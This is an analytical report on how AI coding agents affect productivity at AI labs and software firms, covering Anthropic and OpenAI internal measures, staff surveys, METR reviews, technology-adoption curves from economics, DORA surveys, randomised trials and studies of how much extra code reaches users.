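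Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could often improve on researchers' mistakes but seldom on their good decisions, and researchers don't know during a live session whether they are making a mistake.

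### What the staff think

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The Indian Express reports that in later informal polls on Slack, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with the earlier Mythos 5 model a few months before. The estimate rose from four times to about six, and then to 12, in roughly seven months. The questions may have differed each time, and the people who use the newest model are likely to be the most enthusiastic. A researcher who gets 12 times as much done on her own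 tasks also doesn't make the lab 12 times faster, because she still has to wait for chips and colleagues.

METR (2026), which runs similar surveys, considers them useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research. METR (2026) had already reviewed this argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

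METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. Based on the Risk Report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially long before that. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. It raises no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but still recommends a larger sample and finer answer options.

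### Whether research sped up

Most of these measures describe use or output. The research aims to improve the lab's models, but only one measure tracks how quickly they improve.

| Measure | What it shows | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, cost and agent running time | How heavily staff use agents | OpenAI |
| Share of merged code, lines per engineer | How much code agents write | Anthropic |
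| Experiments per experimenter | How much research activity there is | OpenAI |
| Share of work that Claude leads | How people and AI divide the work | Anthropic, with Claude models as raters |
| Staff polls | How much faster people think they are | Anthropic |
| Growth in benchmark scores | How fast the models improve | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The last row comes from METR's autumn 2026 assessment, which put Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from people working with AI rather than from AI working alone, as quoted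 by thezvi. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has its own reason to track the figure, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic allowed that it might plausibly have passed the threshold. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

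In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a lab's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, but did not find a sustained doubling. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it again concluded that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the statement to investors covers the models the company expects to build and its overall rate of progress, so both statements can be true.

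Anthropic's public position changed from "not yet" to "met" in three months, but the estimates behind it were already close to two in August and hardly changed. Someone reading only the public documents would have seen a sudden jump.

### Safety controls as a brake

OpenAI's September post shows what happened to its computing use when the company tightened its security rules in the summer of 2026. The data cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

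On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Computing use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the computing used on models in the class of Astra, its strongest, went to testing the new safety and security measures.

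On 7 August OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

These percentages show how large a part of the work the new rule affected. If *A* is the computing that went to Astra-class models beforehand and *O* is the computing that went to the others, then

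0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. Of every 100 chips on this work, around 25 were running Astra-class models before the rule and 10 afterward, while the number running other models went from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only two or three chips.

The rule therefore slowed work on the newest model but left the lab about as busy as before. The lab may still have made less progress, since researchers had presumably put those chips on Astra because they expected to learn more from it. One week is also a short period to judge by. The data cover model training, so they are only indirect evidence of how researchers used agents as assistants. The 3.1 agent-workdays figure dates from mid-August, after both sets of restrictions, so the controls evidently did not keep researchers from using agents heavily.

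A similar constraint may slow Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company reaches its threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. Controls like these affect anyone who runs an agent on the company's systems. Some could add steps to a researcher's day, while others, such as automatic monitoring, might let a cautious lab give its agents more freedom.

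Two weeks is a short delay compared with Capital One's years of retraining or Google's campaign for automated tests, but it is longer relative to a lab's own schedule. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so a two-week pause can take up a quarter or more of the time between models.

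## What adoption curves from economics say about these cases

Windows engineers moved to Git in three months, Netflix took seven years to leave its data centres, and Claude's share of Anthropic's code went from a few per cent to more than 80% in fifteen months. These periods start and stop at different kinds of events, so ranking them by length would be misleading. Economists who study how technologies spread usually start by plotting the share of users over time. They then fit a formula to the curve, which tends to look like a stretched S.

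### The logistic curve

The most common formula is the logistic curve:

*f*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *f*(*t*) is the share of engineers, acres or machines using the new technology at time *t*, and exp(*x*) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The ceiling *K* is the share that *f*(*t*) eventually approaches. The midpoint *m* is the date when *f*(*t*) reaches half of *K*. The speed *b*, in units such as "per month", sets how steeply the curve climbs.

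At any moment, the share grows at the rate

*b* × *f* × (1 − *f*/*K*)

which produces the S. If *b* is 0.5 a month and *K* is 100%, a tool with 2% of engineers gains about one percentage point a month. At 50% it gains 12.5 points a month, and at 98% it is back to one, because few people are left to start.

The 10-to-90 time follows from the first formula. Use reaches 10% of the ceiling when exp(−*b*(*t* − *m*)) equals 9, which happens at *t* = *m* − ln(9)/*b*. It reaches 90% when the same expression has fallen to 1/9, at *t* = *m* + ln(9)/*b*. The difference is 2 ln(9)/*b*, or

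ln(81)/*b* ≈ 4.39/*b*

The 10-to-90 time doesn't depend on *K* or *m*, so it can be the same for a tool that ends up with 40% of engineers as for one that ends up with all of them. But estimating *b* from data requires a value for *K*, and early figures contain very little information about it. Suppose 2% of engineers use a tool at launch and 8% use it two months later. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 40% can both pass through those points. They give 15% and 14% for month three, a gap too small to notice, but 61% and 34% for month six.

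Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits an S-shaped curve to corporate card data from 2025, when nearly 40% of US businesses were paying for AI products, and projects about 80% by 2028. Epoch calls the fit naive. The projection depends heavily on the curve's ceiling because less than half of the climb had been observed.

### Hybrid corn

The classic application of adoption curves is to American farming. Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing specially bred lines, yields roughly 15% to 20% more than ordinary seed. Iowa farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with it in 1935 and 90% in 1940. In his doctoral dissertation in economics, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to 31 states and 132 smaller districts to find out why other places took so much longer.

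He rearranged the formula into a straight line, ln(*f*/(*K* − *f*)) = *a* + *bt*. For each area he tried different ceilings on special graph paper until the points lined up, then estimated *a* and *b* from the observations between 5% and 95% of that ceiling. The speed, *b*, was 1.02 a year in Iowa, so use took 4.3 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. In Alabama it was 0.51, which gives 8.6 years, and the ceiling was 80%, compared with 100% in Iowa. Alabama also started about twelve years later, counting the start as the date when use passed 10% of the ceiling.

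Griliches treated why hybrid corn arrived late in some regions as a separate question from why farmers there adopted it slowly. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region's climate, and seed companies entered the areas with the most corn first. Good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s, so he thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for being slow before then. The same distinction between availability and acceptance separates a company's preparation from its engineers' response.

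Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed much of the variation in how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn to profit. A 15% gain in yield adds more bushels to an acre that already yields a lot, and farmers with more acres of corn gained more in total. Farmers with higher yields or more acres switched faster. Profit also helped to explain how widely hybrids were eventually used. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land, and use levelled off at 30% to 60%.

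Sociologists who had studied the same seed asked which individuals adopted it first, and pointed to personality, education and social status. Griliches tried measures of living standards and found that they didn't explain why some states adopted it faster than others. He accepted that such traits could matter for individuals, and that the distinction between "economic" and "sociological" causes was partly a matter of terminology, because poor people and poor corn land went together. His evidence that profit explains adoption is therefore good for regional averages but of little use for predicting which farmers in a county adopt first.

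### Diesel locomotives inside a railway

In a company, managers choose a tool and its use then spreads through the organisation. This is closer to how American railways replaced steam with diesel than to thousands of farmers each choosing their own seed. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, summarised his 1963 study of 30 randomly chosen large railways. For each, he counted the years diesels took to go from 10% to 90% of the locomotive fleet.

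| Years from 10% to 90% diesel | Railways |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 7 | 3 |
| 8 to 10 | 11 |
| 11 to 13 | 7 |
| 14 or more | 3 |

The average was nine years. All 30 bought much the same kind of machine, which was far cheaper to run than steam, so the machine can't explain why some took four times as long as others.

Mansfield modeled the share of its remaining steam capacity that a railway converted to diesel each year, using the return on a diesel, how long the railway had waited before starting, its ready money, and its size. These factors explained about 70% of the variation. Railways that started late converted faster, which Mansfield thought was because they knew more by then about whether diesels were profitable. Railways with more ready money also converted faster.

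The evidence on the other two was weaker. The estimated effect of the return was 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and Mansfield had to rely on the railways' own rough estimates of how quickly diesels had paid for themselves. Smaller railways seemed to convert faster, but that effect was only 1.2 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

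He also found, across several industries, that the companies quickest to adopt one innovation were often slow to adopt the next. If that holds for software, how quickly Facebook changed its website releases is a poor predictor of how quickly it would adopt coding agents.

In *Competitive Diffusion*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993) noted that railways were still ordering new steam locomotives long after the first diesels entered service. Railways that were only waiting for their old engines to wear out would have replaced them with diesels. They concluded that learning about a new technology itself takes resources, and that firms differ because some have not yet spent them.

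### Owning a tool and using it

In *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, Giuliana Battisti and Paul Stoneman studied British engineering firms' use of computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts by following a program. They found that many years after the machines arrived, most firms could be using them while the share of the industry's output made on them was still quite small. The spread within firms tended to lag behind the spread between them. A survey of only whether firms had such a machine would have missed this.

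Stoneman and Battisti (1997), in *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies*, used newly collected data and found little support for the predictions of the field's leading model of what firms do after they first adopt a technology. Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, tested an alternative based on profit. They used each firm's characteristics as a stand-in for how much it would gain from the machines, and their data did not reject this explanation. This does not show that the explanation is right, since the same data might not reject a rival either.

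The same problem is worse with software, because a company can buy a thousand licences in an afternoon. CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which help programmers design and build software, were a well-known disappointment. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, asked why organisations bought these tools and then didn't use them, and thought part of the reason was that managers misunderstood the learning curve.

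In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) named the difference between when firms acquire a technology and when they deploy it the assimilation gap, and measured it by plotting a curve for each. The wider the gap between the curves, the more misleading sales figures are as a guide to use. The gap was very large for CASE tools. It was moderate but still significant for relational databases, which store data in linked tables, and for fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write less code for a given task.

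They gave two reasons why a gap might open. First, some technologies become more valuable as more firms adopt them, so a company may buy early because it expects others to follow, and then have no immediate use for what it bought. Second, some technologies take a lot of learning. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, an earlier paper in the same line of research, calls this burden a "knowledge barrier" and cites a suggestion that many organisations put off adopting until the barrier comes down.

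In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files written for them or changes that list an agent as co-author. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026, about a year after such tools came into wide use. By comparison, continuous integration had reached 40% of a different sample of GitHub projects fifteen years after the first tool for it appeared.

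But the two percentages measure different depths of use. A settings file for continuous integration makes the tests run on every change, whereas a project counts as an adopter of agents if one contributor once saved an instruction file. About half of the estimate is based on such files. However, Robbes and colleagues found a sizeable group of projects that used agents pervasively, so the gap may be smaller than it was for CASE tools. Their figures count projects and don't directly measure the share of a company's engineers who use an agent.

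### Learning from others, or waiting until it pays

Researchers have offered two main explanations for the S shape. In one, often called the epidemic model, people adopt a technology when they learn about it from someone who already uses it. There are few users to learn from at first and few people left to teach at the end, so growth is fastest in the middle.

The other needs no contact between people. Suppose learning a tool and checking its output takes every engineer an hour a week. The weekly time it saves them follows a bell curve with an average of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 20. About 16% of engineers save more than an hour and use the tool. The next version doubles everybody's saving, so 69% now save more than an hour. Use has more than quadrupled, although no engineer has learned anything from a colleague.

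If savings improve steadily, this process also produces an S-shaped curve. Griliches considered using the running total of a bell curve instead of the logistic curve and found almost no difference between them over the usual range of data, so a good fit isn't enough to tell which process produced the data.

If people aren't using a tool because they don't know enough about it, a manager can run demonstrations and seat new users beside experienced ones. If using the tool isn't yet worthwhile for a third of the staff, demonstrations will waste their time, and the manager needs a better tool or a quicker way to check its work.

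Adoption probably depends on both learning from earlier adopters and profit. Mansfield's late starters behaved as if they had learned from earlier ones, and Griliches's farmers responded to profit. The Copilot CLI study at Microsoft also fits this, since colleagues' use predicted who tried the tool much better than it predicted who kept using it.

### Three series from the software cases

At 1mg, the Indian pharmacy, 4% of engineers actively used the coding assistant in month one and 83% in month six. With a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) goes from −3.18 to 1.59 in five months. That gives

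*b* = (1.59 + 3.18)/5 ≈ 0.95 a month

and a 10-to-90 time of 4.39/0.95, or about 4.6 months. If the ceiling was really 85%, the same two points give 3.3 months. Any two rising points fit a logistic curve exactly, so the calculation does not test whether 1mg's engineers followed one.

The reported later level of 60% suggests that they didn't. A logistic curve never falls, and its ceiling can't have been 60% if use reached 83%. To describe a fall, a model has to include people who stop using the tool. If the 83% instead counts recent triers and the 60% counts regular users, 1mg had two curves, with an assimilation gap of 23 percentage points between them.

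Google's figures for the share of new code that AI generates depart from a logistic curve in another way. The share was 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 25% to 50% and going from 50% to 75% each take ln(3)/*b*, a quarter of the 10-to-90 time, but Google's second rise took less time than its first.

| Interval | Length | Speed *b*, per month | Implied 10-to-90 time |
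|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | About 12 months | 0.092 | 48 months |
| 50% to 75% | About 6 months | 0.183 | 24 months |

The autumn figure has no exact month. Moving it a month earlier gives 44 and 28 months, and moving it a month later gives 52 and 20, so the mismatch remains either way. A single curve would have put the 50% mark in July 2025. A lower ceiling makes the mismatch worse, and a higher one isn't possible because a share of code can't exceed 100%.

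No single curve fits the series because it later included agents as well as code completion. Each tool has its own adoption curve, and the two added together can speed up midway.

Anthropic published only the first and last figures in its series, so its 10-to-90 time is again an estimate from two points. If the "low single-digit" share of early 2025 was 3%, the rise to 80% in fifteen months gives a 10-to-90 time of about 14 months. These are shares of lines of code, and how those lines were distributed among engineers is unknown.

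The logistic curve fits Microsoft's internal IT department much better. The department moved its systems to the cloud, and had migrated 10% of them by month 6 and just over 90% by month 48. A curve through those two points gives 28% at month 18 and 72% at month 36, compared with the 28% and 74% the department reported.

The formula can be applied to this case because the ceiling was known and adoption was easy to count. The department was replacing a known set of old systems, so the ceiling was close to 100% from the start, and each system either had moved or had not. But the fit isn't evidence that people learned from each other. A project plan that started slowly and left the hardest systems for last would produce an S-curve without any such learning.

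### The cases side by side

The table gives the dates for each rollout. A dash means nobody has published the figure, and "none" means the company never switched off the alternative.

| Case | Preparation | Time to routine use | Cut-over | Ceiling, or highest level reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondrian, Google | Included in next figure | Under 2 years, no threshold | — | — |
| Critique, Google | — | — | — | Most popular review tool by far |
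| CodeFlow, Microsoft | — | About 2 years to become widespread | — | 40,000 had ever used it |
| Automated testing, Google | — | About 5 years | None | — |
| Test Automation Platform, Google | About 2 years | — | March 2010, many teams in a day | — |
| Website releases, Facebook | About 1 year | 3 days for the last step | April 2017 | 100% of web servers |
| Piper, Google | About 4 years | At cut-over | About 2015 | Everyone |
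| Mercurial, Facebook | About 2 years | — | — | — |
| Git, Windows | About 2 years | 3 months | — | About 88% of engineers by May 2017 |
| Cloud, Netflix | — | About 2 years for most customer traffic | January 2016 | All streaming systems |
| Cloud, Capital One | About 2 years of trials | — | November 2020 | All eight data centres closed |
| Cloud, LinkedIn | — | Not reached in 3 years | None | 100 staff applications |
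| Cloud, Microsoft's IT department | — | 3.5 years from 10% to 90% | — | Over 90% of systems |
| Cloud, US agencies | — | Not reached in nearly 4 years | — | 2% of IT budgets |
| Code completion, Google | About 2 years | Perhaps 2 more years | None | — |
| CodeCompose, Meta | About 1 year | —, but 4 weeks to full access | None | — |
| Copilot CLI, Microsoft | — | — | June 2026 for one division's Claude Code | — |
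| Agents, customer-support company | — | — | None | 80% to 86% had used one |
| DeputyDev, 1mg | — | Under 6 months, threshold unclear | None | 83% or 60% |
| Codex, OpenAI research | — | A little over a year for the median researcher | None | At least half use agents daily |
| Claude Code, Anthropic | — | 15 months, by share of code | None | Over 80% of merged code |

A third of the rows have no figure in the ceiling column, and without one we can't calculate the 10-to-90 time, which is how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The other rows measure the ceiling in different units, including engineers, servers, budgets and lines of code. Only Microsoft's IT department published enough data to check a curve against.

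More than half of the rows lack a preparation time, but the reported times are easier to compare and range from about one to four years. No published account includes a preparation time for a coding agent. Companies that buy an agent avoid most of the building, but OpenAI and Anthropic built their own, and the table leaves out the years of work behind their models.

### Tools that improve, and tools that arrive by order

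In the logistic formula, *K* and *b* are constants, and no term represents improvements in the technology. Griliches later wrote that time in his curve was essentially exogenous, meaning that it moved adoption along from outside the model.

A better version of a tool can raise the adoption ceiling partway through a rollout. Suppose the first version suits 30% of engineers and spreads at a speed of 0.6 a month, with its midpoint in month five. By month 12 almost 30% use it, and an analyst would reasonably conclude that the rollout was over, with a 10-to-90 time of 7.3 months. Then a second version arrives that suits 90%. Use climbs again at the same speed and reaches nine-tenths of the new ceiling around month 17, which makes the 10-to-90 time for that ceiling about 13 months. The extra six months come from the period when use had leveled off and could rise further only if the tool's developers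 improved it.

An adoption curve with a constant ceiling can fit even when the product keeps improving. Seed companies kept replacing their hybrids with better ones, and Griliches noted that this could shift the ceilings, but a constant ceiling fitted nearly every area well. Google's code completion changed more relative to its starting point, and most of the growth in its use came from those changes.

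People who already have a tool can switch to a better version very quickly. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, moved to the newest model within two months. Customers could plug the new model into software they already had. A lab's adoption figures for a research assistant will combine fast switches like these with the slower process of researchers learning what to delegate, and a single fitted *b* would average the two.

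A rollout that management imposes on one date doesn't follow the S curve, because that shape depends on people or parts of a company switching at different times. When 2,000 Windows engineers all changed systems over one weekend, *b* came out very large, though no one had been persuaded to switch. Facebook's steps in web traffic look a little like the start of an S, but its engineers chose the size of each step to limit the damage from a fault.

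Mansfield's railways fall between the farmers and the Windows engineers. Each railway's management decided for its whole fleet but had to pay for every locomotive, so even a determined railway needed three or four years. Software costs little to copy, so a company can switch in a weekend once it has finished preparing. For Piper, the Windows move and Facebook's releases, the years in the preparation column are a better measure of how fast the company moved than any speed fitted to the switch.

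## How the productivity gain was measured, and when it arrived

An adoption curve shows when engineers began to use a tool, but productivity gains can come much later, and when they appear depends on what the company counts as output. In most studies from 2025 and 2026, engineers who used AI agents wrote a lot more code. Researchers who followed that code through review and release found much smaller gains there, and some found none they could distinguish from chance.

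### One team, three measurements

DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, looks at releases and for years used four measures. Deployment frequency is how often a team releases software. Lead time is how long a change takes to get from an engineer's saved edit to users. Change failure rate is the share of releases that need urgent repair, and recovery time is how long the repair takes. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, announced a fifth measure, rework rate, which is the share of releases that a team makes only because of an incident.

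In 2021, Nicole Forsgren, a founder of DORA, and her colleagues proposed SPACE, a framework that covers more than releases. Its five dimensions are satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Forsgren and her colleagues advise companies to combine measures from several of these. Telemetry is narrower because it only counts events such as merged pull requests.

Suppose eight engineers maintain an appointment system for dental clinics and start using coding agents at the beginning of a month.

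| Measure | Month before | Month with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry: merged pull requests | 96 | 144 |
| DORA: releases | 20 | 20 |
| DORA: lead time | 2 days | 3 days |
| DORA: releases that needed urgent repair | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| DORA: recovery time | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| SPACE, satisfaction: engineers who enjoy the work | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| SPACE, performance: clinics' requests completed | 12 | 12 |
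| SPACE, activity: merged pull requests | 96 | 144 |
| SPACE, communication: usual wait for a colleague's review | 4 hours | 11 hours |
| SPACE, efficiency: uninterrupted hours per engineer per week | 14 | 11 |

The team is 50% more productive as measured by telemetry. By DORA's measures, it delivers changes more slowly and breaks things twice as often, but repairs them faster. SPACE gives no single score. Its measures show that the engineers are happier and busier, while the clinics got exactly what they got the month before. Suppose 18 of the 48 extra pull requests corrected the agents' earlier mistakes and the other 30 tidied up old code. The tidying might make the team faster next year, but this month's figures can't include that.

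A company can collect many of these figures by asking people or by checking its logs. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Google researchers warn against treating logs as objective, because companies record events differently and people still have to interpret them.

### What DORA's surveys found

DORA's annual results are based on what people report about their teams in surveys. In 2024 DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput, its combined measure of delivery speed, and a 7.2% rise in instability, its measure of failed releases.

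In June and July 2025 DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers, 90% of whom used AI at work. This time, heavier adopters of AI reported higher throughput than otherwise similar people who had adopted it less, but they still reported more instability. DORA's researchers think people had learned where AI helps, and that the tools and companies' ways of using them had improved, though a survey can't show which of these mattered.

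The change of sign is easier to trust than its size. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, DORA's lead said the team expressed the effects in different units in the two years and that the 2025 improvement was not huge. The measure of adoption is also a little odd, because it combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People who trust AI may see their team's speed more favorably, which would link adoption to throughput even if AI had no effect. That wouldn't explain why the same people reported more failures, so I find the instability result more convincing than the throughput result.

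DORA's researchers tested whether AI makes failures matter less by helping teams fix them quickly. They found no sign that instability did less harm to product performance, or contributed less to burnout, among heavier AI adopters.

The 2025 survey also came too early to provide much evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode. No later survey fills the gap. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still inviting visitors to its website to wait for the 2026 survey. But in September 2026, Circei (2026) reported in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA would run no survey that year and publish no 2026 report, and would do qualitative and observational research instead. Circei runs Waydev, a software company that competes with DORA for readers' attention, but the announcement was simple to report.

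### METR's two trials

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from projects they already worked on. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, so enthusiasm for the tools can't explain the result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% more efficient.

This gap between belief and measurement weakens the evidence from every survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them, including DORA's, in which more than 80% of respondents thought it had raised their productivity. It doesn't show that such beliefs are always wrong by the same amount or in the same direction.

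METR started a larger trial in August 2025. Six months later METR (2026) published the results along with a warning that they were unreliable.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Started | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 10 from the first trial, 47 new |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI, returning developers | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
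| Change in time with AI, new developers | — | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, and both of those from the second trial include no effect. The larger problem was that the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

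A trial can miss much of the productivity gain if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save her 10% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. It would save her 22% overall, but if she withholds those three, the trial measures 10%.

Agents also made time harder to record, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that the developers it studied were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it described its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

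It is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from picking tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit people for the group without AI. Setting the same task for everyone, as Google did in its 2024 trial, avoids the problem of withheld tasks but is less realistic than letting developers bring their own.

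Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Vibe Coding* and suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the age of the code. They conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. This fits the results at the customer-support company that aimed to double its output, where AI raised output more in newer repositories. METR's second trial fits less well, because its new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, but saved less time than the returning developers. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

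### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and used Microsoft's records to identify when they began using AI tools. By then, so many people used AI privately that a developer who seemed not to use it might well have been doing so. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

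The estimate covers the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
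| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that reported lines of code could claim a gain of more than 1,600% from the same tools that raised releases by 30%. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is also measured in lines.

Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. This means that if AI-written code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of their own work. More code is of little use without people to review it, combine it and decide what to release.

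Counting releases may miss some of the gain, because each release might contain more than it used to. The researchers also measured how much people used new apps from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 on every site except SourceForge, where it changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, which includes most of what an AI lab's researchers write. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which counted new code on public sites, gives a similar warning. It found that public activity has accelerated since agents came into use, but this doesn't show that people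 are producing more usable software or that agents caused the rise.

#### Review at 718 companies

The best evidence from inside companies comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). It uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later. Adoption dates differed partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some firms.

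After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. These gains are much smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found. This seems to be mainly because they average over everyone at the firm, including people who hardly used the agents, while Demirer and colleagues studied open-source developers who chose to start using one and were more enthusiastic.

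Chen and Stratton then counted resolved issues. An issue is an entry in a company's task list, such as a fault to fix or a feature to add, and in their data it counts as resolved once the work is in use. The number rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, but a modest gain is still possible. To check whether teams were now tackling bigger issues, they used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

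Review delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The customer-support company, by contrast, merged twice as many pull requests per developer, but it merged nearly a third of them without human review. The number of merged pull requests, the most common figure in telemetry, depends on how strictly a company checks them as well as on how fast its engineers work.

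Firms did not use the gain to shrink their workforce either. Chen and Stratton found no effect of agents on total employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

Teams benefit unevenly. CircleCI (2026), which sells a continuous integration service, analysed 28 million automated runs from September 2025. The average number of runs a day rose 59% in a year, but the top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs while the median team gained 4%. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the analysis, adds that the median team's activity rose 15% on code still in development but fell 7% on the main branch, the shared version from which teams release. Both companies sell help with testing and delivery, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a bottleneck there, but their figures agree with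 those of the independent researchers.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind these bottlenecks is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 to show how little a computer gains from extra processors when part of its work has to happen in sequence. The earlier formula for code migrations gave the share of the original time that a project still takes. Dividing 1 by it gives the speed-up, where *s* is again the share of the work that becomes *k* times faster:

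1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

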